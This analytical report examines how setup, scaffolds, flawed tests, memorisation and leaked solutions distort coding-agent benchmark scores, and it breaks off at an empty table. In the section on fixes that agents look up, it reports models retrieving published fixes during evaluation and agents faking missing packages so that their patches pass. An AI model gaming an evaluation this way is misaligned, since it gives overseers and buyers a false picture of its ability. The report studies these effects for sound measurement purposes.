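How an evaluator schedules runs can determine which kind of error a disturbance causes. Slow servers on one afternoon affect every run made that afternoon, but their effect averages out over runs on many days. Crashes can turn a success into a failure but never the reverse, so even random crashes keep the average below the score the model would otherwise get, however many runs are made.

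### Memory and time limits

Anthropic published *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* in February 2026 after seeing crashes on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The company's scores did not match the public leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the computing environment. Each task runs in a container, a sealed-off share of a computer. One setting guarantees the container a certain amount of memory and processing power, and another sets the limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark specifies, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that was going well. The leaderboard's provider allowed such spikes.

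Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks at six settings, from this strict limit to no limit.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The specified amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise (*p* = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points (*p* < 0.01) |

Raising resources to as much as three times the specified amount prevented crashes but barely improved the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost four. Even if every attempt saved from crashing had succeeded, more than two points of that rise must have come from attempts that had not been crashing. With more memory, the model could install large packages or run heavy test suites that it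 could not before.

Even if every model ran under the same memory limit, the choice of limit would affect which models pass. One Terminal-Bench task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data analysis, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any solution code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. Neither a tight nor a generous limit is obviously correct.

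The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points on 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure this.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. It bases this on a spread of just under two points across moderate resource settings, plus a statistical uncertainty that it puts at one to two points. This threshold sensibly allows for differences in setup, but it is too lenient as a general rule for Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so a four-point gap could be due to chance even if the settings matched.

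The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that no longer affected the results, including a time limit of eight hours for every task. Leading models now rarely run out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

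Under the older time limits, a slow model could fail tasks it was able to solve. Anthropic reran two models with a four-hour limit, about four times the usual, and with the task fixes from version 2.1.

| Conditions | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0, each developer's own figure | 82.0% | 75.1% | 6.9 |
| Version 2.0, both run by Anthropic | 82.0% | 68.3% | 13.7 |
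| Repaired tasks and four hours, both run by Anthropic | 92.1% | 75.3% | 16.8 |

Mythos Preview leads in every row, but its lead more than doubles. Anthropic changed the time limit and the tasks together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. It also did not run the two models in the same scaffold. OpenAI's figure came from a specialised scaffold, which may be why it is 6.8 points higher than Anthropic's for the same model and benchmark version.

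### Scaffolds, effort and token limits

According to Epoch AI, switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changes GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. Epoch AI found that the scaffold affects scores more than any other part of the setup, especially for weaker models. OpenAI reports that its models score up to 3% higher on the same benchmark through its newer software interface, so an evaluator who uses the older one may underrate them.

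Epoch AI changed several parts of its SWE-bench Verified setup at once in February 2026, so the rise in its scores can't be attributed to any single change. According to its SWE-bench page, each attempt can now use up to two million tokens of new text and 20 million tokens of text the model has already processed. Models reach those limits only in unusual cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop, so raising the limits further would probably have little effect.

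The scaffold matters much more under tight limits. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to a 20,480-token context window and eight minutes per attempt on 169 Verified tasks. One version of the scaffold kept the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second, a gain of 17 percentage points.

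With generous limits, elaborate scaffolds may add nothing. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two commercial coding products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. In repeated resampling of the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's scaffold in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from eight million to 32 million tokens barely changed its result. METR cautions that the products might do better in ordinary use, because its connections to them were rough and people normally use them interactively.

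*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1% when a minimal adapter connected it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The paper's own tests found no scaffold that was consistently best. Scaffolds did affect the pass rate in particular pairings with models, but whether they raised or lowered it depended on the model.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that across 642 tasks, the choice of task explained 32% of the variance in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the scaffold only 0.3%. This appears to contradict the findings above, but the shares refer to single passes and failures, which vary so much that a small share can still be a large gap in scores. If the models solved about half the tasks, 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.7 points between scaffolds, which is more than the gap between many leading models.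 The scaffold had a more obvious effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

Using more tokens does not always produce a better score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) describes two results for Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which the lower-scoring scaffold used about 65 times as many input tokens as the other. Some coding products also adjust reasoning effort automatically. Epoch AI warns on its *Terminal-Bench* page that evaluators sometimes can't correct for this or even find out which level the model used.

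### Two uniform tests of SWE-Bench Pro

Running every model in the same scaffold is supposed to make models comparable. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, and Scale AI each did this with SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* used Terminus-2, and Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard used mini-SWE-agent for its newer entries. Both scaffolds give the model little more than a command line.

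| Who ran the test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS | 50.5% | 56.7% | Opus 4.6, by 6.2 points |
| Scale AI | 59.1% | 51.9% | GPT-5.4, by 7.2 points |
| Each model's developer | 57.7% | 53.4% | GPT-5.4, by 4.3 points |

CAIS and Scale AI measured gaps between the models that differ by 13.4 points. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, because its standard error would be only about 3.7 points even if all four scores had independent errors. Evidently, either the two simple scaffolds suit the models differently or some other setting affects them differently. For example, CAIS allowed 100 minutes per task and blocked GitHub so that models could not look up the solutions. Whatever the cause, a ranking from one uniform scaffold may not hold in another.

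CAIS also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. GPT-5.4 rose to 54.7%, while the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano rose from 37.4% to 52.1%. The full model's lead was therefore 13.1 points in the plain Terminus-2 scaffold but 2.6 in Codex. A buyer who saw only the Codex scores might wrongly assume that the two models were nearly tied in Terminus-2 as well. Developers' figures are not always the highest, though. CAIS's score for Opus 4.6 was 3.3 points above Anthropic's own.

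A change in limits also distorts the benchmark's history. Scale AI explained that the original paper's limits of $2 and 50 turns per attempt had held the models back. GPT-5 led the paper's results with 23.3%. In the first reruns, which removed the cost cap and allowed 250 turns, *SWE-Bench Pro* listed the same model at 36.3%, and the current leaderboard lists it at 41.8%. Other settings may also have changed.

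The 57-point rise that OpenAI reported on this benchmark, from 23.3% to 80.3%, starts from the capped score. Measured from the 41.8% scored under looser test conditions, the rise is 38.5 points, so those conditions may account for about a third of the apparent progress. The remaining rise is still too steep to look like a plateau. Scale AI's leaderboard still ranks capped and uncapped results in one list, with the capped ones in grey.

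The setup can matter less on an easier test. When Vals AI ran SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, Opus 5 scored 97.0%, one point above Anthropic's own result. The next two models were within 0.8 points of Opus 5, or four tasks, so a rerun could easily change the order.

### Whether a model should be tested in its own scaffold

People usually use a model through a product such as Claude Code or Codex, often made by the company that trained the model. Lewis argues that evaluators should test the model and scaffold as one system, because changing the scaffold changes what the same model can accomplish. On this view, a developer that reports a score from its best setup is not inflating the score. Testing GPT-5.4 nano in Terminus-2 would underrate it for someone who plans to run it in Codex, and a restrictive setup would be even less useful to a safety team trying to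 find the most a model can do.

The argument is sound for choosing a product, provided the buyer will use the same setup and settings, but it doesn't justify crediting the whole score to the model. Epoch AI recommends comparing models in a standard scaffold and using leading products to find the limits of current ability. It warns that tailoring a scaffold to each model risks tuning the scaffold to the test. SWE-bench has separate leaderboards for complete systems and for models in a minimal scaffold. The CAIS and Scale AI results suggest that model comparisons need at least two common scaffolds, since a lead in both is much better evidence that one model is better than a lead in only one.

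Products also change while the model stays the same, so even a fair score for a complete system can go out of date. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort in March 2026 and restored it in April after users complained. In April it also told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had revealed no problem. Anthropic later removed the prompt's instructions line by line and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed that the word limits had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic withdrew the limits after four days.

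## Audits of tasks, graders and leaked solutions

Rerunning a model can't correct a faulty task, because a test that rejects good code rejects it every time. Finding such faults requires examining the tasks. Audits in 2026 found serious faults in a sixth to a third of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The leading models still pass many of these faulty tasks, sometimes through skill and sometimes by remembering or looking up the fix that the original programmers published.

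### Tests that reject good code

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. One of these tasks concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes. The issue is a request for the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmer chose and that doesn't appear in the issue. A patch could draw the diagrams correctly and still fail,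 because the test file crashes if there is no function with that name.

In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide because they checked for work that was not in the task description. For example, one SymPy issue is that `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, sometimes misses the solution *x* = 0. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues with the same function, and the hidden tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had assorted faults.

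The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 for tests that require details missing from the task description. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and asked whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that the tests would reject. They flagged a task only if both answers were yes. Among tasks that people had reviewed earlier, this method flagged 89% of those judged overly strict and 4% of those judged sound.

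It flagged 117 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). The Pro figure is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks known to be sound, so they couldn't measure false alarms on that benchmark. The accuracy figures for both benchmarks come from clear cases, and borderline tasks are probably harder to judge.

Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by having a model loosen the strict requirements in the flagged Verified tasks and running the loosened tests on 2,186 failed patches from the 30 highest-scoring leaderboard submissions. Of these patches, 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. Most of the patches they inspected from this second group had fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the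 61% are probably wrong in the same way, but the difference between the two rates is good evidence that many flagged tests had rejected correct code.

### What models remembered

The audit also looked for signs that models had been trained on the gold patches. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. It gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and let it adapt its questions over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much task-specific knowledge each answer revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the solution in its questions.

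OpenAI found strong examples for all three models. GPT-5.2 received the identifier and part of the description of the Django task about a missing username, and reproduced the two-line gold patch exactly. Gemini received only the identifier of another Django task, and gave details of the task's description and the exact fix. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and a four-line condition word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library.

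These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much they had seen or how far it raised their scores. OpenAI published examples but no count of contaminated tasks. It also had no control group, such as tasks written after the models' training had ended, to show how often a well-informed guess could be mistaken for memory. The lack of a control group matters most for short patches, which a good programmer might reproduce by chance. OpenAI acknowledges that the three models probably differ in ability, so we can't use the probe to determine which developer's models are the most contaminated.

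The Astropy example does not prove that Opus 4.5 had seen the solution. The lines it quoted are the ones the gold patch deletes, so they were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and a model working on the task would find them in the repository anyway. Quoting them proves only that Opus 4.5 had seen Astropy's source code.

GPT-5.2's reasoning on one Django task gives more direct evidence. The tests, which the model couldn't see, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 drew on its knowledge of a later version of Django, writing that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and decided to implement it. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible, and memory may explain some of the other solutions too.

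Anthropic tried to measure how much memorisation had contributed to Claude Mythos Preview's scores. A Claude model compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the patch came from memory. Signs of memorisation included identical comments, and identical code where other approaches were possible. If any attempt by any of the compared models looked memorised, Anthropic dropped the task for all of them. At its reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 had been about 13 points on Verified and 24 on Pro, and Anthropic found that it narrowed by at most 3.5 points.

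This is good evidence that copying did not produce most of the lead, but weaker evidence about subtler kinds of memory, because the filter detects copied text. A model that remembered only the name `edit_only` and wrote everything else itself could easily go undetected. When Anthropic put suspect tasks back in, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed roughly level. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder ones.

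### The ceiling that scores passed

If no model could pass any of the 82 flawed Verified tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. That limit seemed plausible in February 2026, when the best published score was 80.9%. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 95.0%, passing about 475 tasks and failing about 25. Even if all 25 failures were on flawed tasks, it passed the other 57 flawed tasks.

The same arithmetic works for any benchmark. If *F* of its *n* tasks are flawed and a model passes *S* tasks, then the model has passed at least

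*F* + *S* − *n*

of the flawed ones. For the 96.0% that Claude Opus 5 scored in July, the minimum is 62. So the flawed tasks did not set a hard ceiling. OpenAI had not quite claimed that they did, since it described them as "extremely difficult or impossible", but the slow gains before February had made a ceiling easy to believe in.

There are three main ways a model could have passed those 57 tasks without looking up the answer. It could have remembered what the tests required, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with `edit_only`, or it could have guessed. The task could also have been unfair but still possible for a very good programmer.

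Guessing can work because models often make the same choices as the original programmers. A good sense of a project's naming habits or usual error messages can be enough. Aggarwal and Hu found that the 30 leading submissions passed, on average, 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Nearly all of those submissions passed four tasks that both judges had flagged but human reviewers had considered fine. One of the four requires an exact error message, and another requires a list in a particular order.

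Some requirements are much harder to guess. One issue is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to follow a standard that puts a program's data in a particular folder. The hidden test instead requires the folder for temporary cached files. None of the 30 submissions passed. If a newer model passes this task, it more likely remembered or looked up the fix than used good judgement.

Passing the SymPy task is more likely to reflect real skill. A careful programmer who reworked `nthroot_mod` to handle every kind of input might fix all three faults without knowing that anyone had reported the other two. OpenAI's reviewers were right to call the tests unfair, because the tests check more than the description specifies, but a model that passes them has still done more thorough work than one that fails.

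Nobody has determined which of these explanations applies to each of the 57 passes. To help do so, Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models for the unstated details, once with only the issue and once with the repository as well. A detail that a model can supply from the issue alone probably comes from memory, while one that it can supply only with the repository is probably inferred.

The best Verified score rose from 80.9% to 95.0%, a gain of about 70 tasks, which is fewer than the 82 flawed tasks. In principle, the entire rise could have come from flawed tasks, with no gain on the rest. In that case, Opus 4.5, which scored the 80.9%, would have to have passed at most about 12 of the 82. That seems low, given that GPT-5.2 had passed 31 nearly impossible tasks at around the same time. But the Verified totals can't rule out that flawed tasks supplied much of the gain.

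### The same test for SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, five months after recommending it as a replacement. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews.

In the first review, investigator agents built on Codex searched each task's repository, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. They repeated each audit several times before a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks (27.4%) were judged to be broken. In the second, five experienced engineers examined each task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Both figures could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

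The audit sorted the faults into four main kinds:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the prompt does not specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a developer could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass.
- Misleading prompts contradict the tests or point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

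Low-coverage tests are the only fault that mainly raises scores, so we should leave them out when testing for a ceiling. The engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. The table compares the ceilings that different counts would imply with scores that models later reached or had already reached.

| Tasks assumed to be impossible | Number | Implied ceiling | Score reached | Fewest of them passed |
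|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, OpenAI's audit | 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 95.0% | 57 |
| Pro, agent-assisted review | 200 of 731 | 72.6% | 80.3% | 56 |
| Pro, engineers' review | 249 of 731 | 65.9% | 80.3% | 105 |
| Pro, engineers' review without low-coverage tests | 180 of 731 | 75.4% | 80.3% | 36 |

Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on Pro, passing about 587 tasks and failing 144. Even if all its failures were on broken tasks, it passed at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged to be broken. Up to 69 of those passes could have come from tests that accept incomplete work. The remaining passes, at least 36, must have come about in one of the ways described for Verified or because the model looked up the fix.

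When tests have low coverage, passing them is also weaker evidence that the model completed the task. In one task, the model has to add a caching layer to a program, but the tests check only how the code handles errors, so a version that never stores anything would pass. Reviewers who read passing patches can catch some of these failures, but the benchmark's score still counts them as passes.

Repairing the tasks is a more direct way to find out what held scores down. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642. These changes affected 66% of the original tasks, about twice the share that OpenAI had called broken, and Scale AI had little reason to exaggerate the faults in its own test. The two figures measure different things, though. In 228 of the 391 repaired tasks, the main problem was the grading setup or the computing environment,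 and many of those repairs were small.

To revise the instructions, the team had 23 engineers review the flagged problems. A second engineer then had to solve each repaired task using only the new text. One task is to list the applications installed on a Mac. The test required an application's name without its `.app` ending, but the instructions did not say to remove it. No system had solved this task before the repair, but all five systems in the comparison did once the instructions included the missing rule.

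On the repaired set, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and failed only four. Anthropic had measured it at 79.2% on the original set, or about 152 failures. The repair dropped 89 tasks, so even if Opus 5 had failed all of those, at least 59 of its other failures must have become passes. A different scaffold and chance may explain some of these, and clearer instructions surely made some tasks easier. Still, the result suggests that most of what looked like a limit on Opus 5's ability came from the tasks and their grading. The best models now have almost no room left to improve on the repaired test.

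### How wrong verdicts change a gap

An audit can count faulty tasks or individual attempts that the grader judged wrongly. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, a company with its own coding benchmark, counted wrong verdicts on SWE-Bench Pro and found them in about a third of the attempts it reviewed.

Datacurve has an interest in this result because its DeepSWE benchmark competes with SWE-Bench Pro, and Cognition has a similar interest because of its FrontierCode benchmark. But audits by OpenAI and Scale AI also found widespread faults, and neither company was promoting a rival test of the same kind. DeepSWE tries to avoid grading faults. According to Epoch AI, its graders check what the code does rather than how it is written. Its tasks may still not be representative of programming work. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu found that few of DeepSWE's 113 tasks resembled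 Luu's own programming work.

To see what wrong verdicts do to a comparison, let *q* be the share of tasks on which a model's patch is really correct. Let *f* be the false fail rate, the share of correct patches that the grader rejects, and *g* the false pass rate, the share of wrong patches that it accepts. Then

measured score = *q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*g*.

A perfect model, with *q* = 1, would score only 1 − *f*, so the false fail rate sets the ceiling. If *f* and *g* are the same for models A and B, subtracting one score from the other gives

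measured gap = (*q*(A) − *q*(B)) × (1 − *f* − *g*).

False fails and false passes therefore shrink the gap equally, though they move the scores in opposite directions. The table shows the effect on two models that really solve 70% and 60% of the tasks.

| False fail rate | False pass rate | Model A's score | Model B's score | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 |
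| 20% | 0% | 56.0% | 48.0% | 8.0 |
| 0% | 20% | 76.0% | 68.0% | 8.0 |
| 20% | 20% | 62.0% | 56.0% | 6.0 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 3.3 |

In the last row, a third of all verdicts are wrong, as in Datacurve's review, and a ten-point advantage looks like a near-tie. If all of those errors were false fails, the measured gap would be about five points. Detecting a six-point gap also takes nearly three times as many tasks as detecting a ten-point gap, if the models disagree at the same rate.

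Grader errors can make models of clearly different ability score close together. They can also make equally able models score differently, but only if the error rates differ between the models. Suppose models A and B both solve 80% of tasks correctly and the grader never passes wrong code. If the grader rejects 5% of A's correct patches and 10% of B's, A scores 76% and B scores 72%.

Several things could cause such differences. A model that has memorized the original fix will use the names that the tests require. A model whose coding style happens to resemble that of the original programmers will have fewer correct patches rejected. Thoroughness can also lower a model's score. In 44 runs on the original Pro tasks, Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, edited test files that the hidden tests also change, so the old grader couldn't install its tests and recorded a failure.

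Aggarwal and Hu's regrading suggests how large the effect might be on SWE-bench Verified. If every patch that passed the loosened tests on a flagged task counted as a success, the 30 leading submissions would each gain 33 to 60 tasks. Twenty-eight of them would change rank, some by as many as ten places. Two submissions, from the companies EPAM and Atlassian, had tied at 384 tasks but would move to 422 and 438, a gap of 3.2 percentage points.

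The gap between the first and last of the 30 would also grow, from 43 tasks to 50, as expected if faulty tests had been shrinking real differences. These are upper limits, because some of the patches that now pass are wrong. But loosening tests the judges had not flagged added only two to six tasks per submission, so most of the difference between submissions comes from the flagged tasks.

### Fixes that agents look up

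A model can find a fix during the test instead of remembering it. The repaired code is on the public web, and some evaluators' computing environments also contained the project's later history, including the fix. Several groups have shown that SWE-Bench Pro has publicly leaked solutions, contradicting Anthropic's earlier report on Mythos Preview (April 2026), which described the benchmark as having "no public ground-truth leakage".

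In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had a model read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 63% of the successful attempts, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Most of these fixes came from the web and some from the project's stored history. Jain then removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the models again on Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of about 300 similar tasks in nine programming languages.

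| Test | Model | Open access | Access blocked | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

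Jain works for Cursor, which makes Composer 2.5 and prefers its own private benchmark to public ones. Cursor therefore has a reason to criticise public tests, but Composer 2.5 lost more points on Pro than any other model in the study, which makes the result more credible.

A model that retrieves a fix may not need it. The successes in which Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix made up about 55 points of its 87.1% score, but its score fell by only 14.1 points when access was blocked. If the block affected only those tasks, Opus 4.8 could solve about three-quarters of them without retrieving the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar result. One frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them after the team blocked GitHub. The 114 it no longer solved are worth 15.6 points on the original benchmark.

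Luck explains some of these losses, but probably not most. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes another group's repair of the benchmark, in which closing the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures but only 15 of its failures into passes. Luck alone would have produced more equal numbers.

The size of the effect also depends on the test conditions. Jain notes that models looked for fixes more often when the prompt told them to work without stopping. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) studied only the stored history in Pro's public environments and found that it raised scores by up to 6.9 points. The SWE-bench maintainers have since removed later history from their own environments, and CAIS also hid it in its tests of Pro. Scores from before and after such changes are not directly comparable.

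Benchmark scores can exaggerate progress when models can look up fixes. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points more than Opus 4.6 with open access, but only 6.0 points more with access blocked.

They can also hide a difference between near-tied models. On the same test, Composer 2.5 led GPT-5.4 by only 0.15 points with open access, but GPT-5.4 led by 3.6 points when access was blocked. Chance could produce a 3.6-point lead on about 300 tasks, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 is the better model. On Pro, blocking access widened Opus 4.8's lead over Composer 2.5 from 12.4 points to 19.0, which is harder to attribute to chance.

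Agents can still take some shortcuts without network access. In the tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, some agents that could not download a software package made a fake version of it outside their patch. Their solutions passed in the environment where they had worked, but failed when the team applied the patch to a fresh copy of the environment. The team now grades every patch in a fresh copy and also checks the patches for fake packages.

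Whether a looked-up fix should count depends on what the score is for. Programmers often look things up, and Jain accepts that some tests should measure how well an agent uses everything available to it. But a firm's own new bugs have no published fixes, so the score with access blocked is the better guide for a buyer who wants a model to repair them.

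## Comparing the same models on harder tests, unseen code and combined scales

Faulty grading can hide a real difference between two models on one test, but it is unlikely to hide it on every test. One way to check a near-tie is therefore to compare the same models on other tests at about the same date. Models that are close on one test are often far apart on another. For example, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra scored within 0.2 points of one another on FrontierCode 1.1 but differed by up to 13.4 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But the order of the models changes from test to test, and many of the tests that separate them have few tasks.

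### Four models in June 2026

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it compared the model with other leading models. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives scores on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierCode Diamond, the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks. Gemini's Diamond score comes from Lu and colleagues.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro (731 tasks) | FrontierCode Diamond (50 tasks) |
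|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 4.7% |

Strictly, 80.3% is the score of Mythos 5, and Fable 5 itself scored 80.0%.

The models rank in the same order on both tests. The closest pair on SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed by 4.4 points. A gap that large on 731 tasks would rarely occur by chance, but a different scaffold could produce it, since scores from two uniform tests of other models on this benchmark differed by far more.

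Anthropic also published SWE-bench Verified scores of 95.0% and 88.6% for the two Claude models. The gap between them grows from 6.4 points on Verified to about 11 on Pro and 15.9 on Diamond, but much of that growth comes from the percentage scale, which compresses differences near 100%. In log-odds, the gaps are about 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0. The 6.4-point gap on Verified was therefore already large, and Pro separated the two models least, perhaps because of its faulty tasks.

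Diamond also has few tasks, so its scores are imprecise. The standard error could be as high as 6.4 points for Fable 5's score and 4.8 for Opus 4.8's. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 amounts to fewer than four tasks. Lu and colleagues give GPT-5.5 a slightly higher score, 6.3%, which would make that lead even smaller.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

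Maintainers from 36 open-source projects wrote FrontierCode's criteria and spent more than 40 hours on each task. The graders check several properties of a patch.

| Property | Check |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Hidden tests pass on the new code |
| It breaks nothing and follows the project's build and style rules | The project's own commands finish without errors |
| The model's own tests are useful | They fail on the old, faulty code |
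| The patch changes only what it needs to | The changed files and lines stay within set limits |
| The code is readable and fits the project | A language model compares the change with a written criterion |

The check on the model's own tests catches those that look good but pass on code that still has the bug they were written to detect.

FrontierCode also adjusts tests that require a specific function name or error message. A language model edits the tests to fit the names in the patch, and the grader then runs the edited tests as usual. This should keep correct patches from failing, but it may also let some wrong ones pass, as happened when Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests of SWE-bench Verified.

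To look for such errors, each task's author tries to pass with a lazy or incomplete solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to check whether the grader accepts it, and four solutions of different quality, which should earn scores spread between 0 and 100%.

Cognition reports that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Elsewhere in its announcement, it applies the 81% to all misclassifications, which is a different claim. Outsiders can't easily check either claim because the tasks are private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

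This kind of grading can separate models that tie on ordinary tests. Suppose two models each write working code for 80% of tasks. If 50% of the first model's working patches also meet the maintainers' other requirements, it passes 40% of the tasks. If only 30% of the second model's do, it passes 24%. The two models would tie on an ordinary test but differ by 16 points on FrontierCode.

### Why the hardest tasks do not separate models best

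FrontierCode's results can also show which tasks separate models. Its Diamond set has 50 tasks, Main adds the next 50, and Extended has all 150. Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, 34.3% and 51.8% on the three sets. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 3.8%, 16% and 37%. If each model used the same effort setting throughout, we can work out its average score on each group of 50 tasks by subtracting its total score on the smaller sets from its total on the larger ones.

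| Group of tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% | 8 points |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% | 27 points |
| Hardest 50 (Diamond) | 13% | 4% | 10 points |

The middle group produced by far the largest gap. Both models solve most of the easy tasks and fail most of the hardest ones, so their scores can't differ much in either of those groups. A new test on which every model scores below 10% may therefore be no better for ranking them than an old one on which they all score above 90%, though it has more room to record future progress.

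### The newest models

The autumn models are harder to compare, partly because each developer's launch table covers different tests. For some of the published scores, the number of tasks is enough to calculate a confidence interval.

| Test | Tasks | Higher score | Lower score | Widest 95% interval for the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
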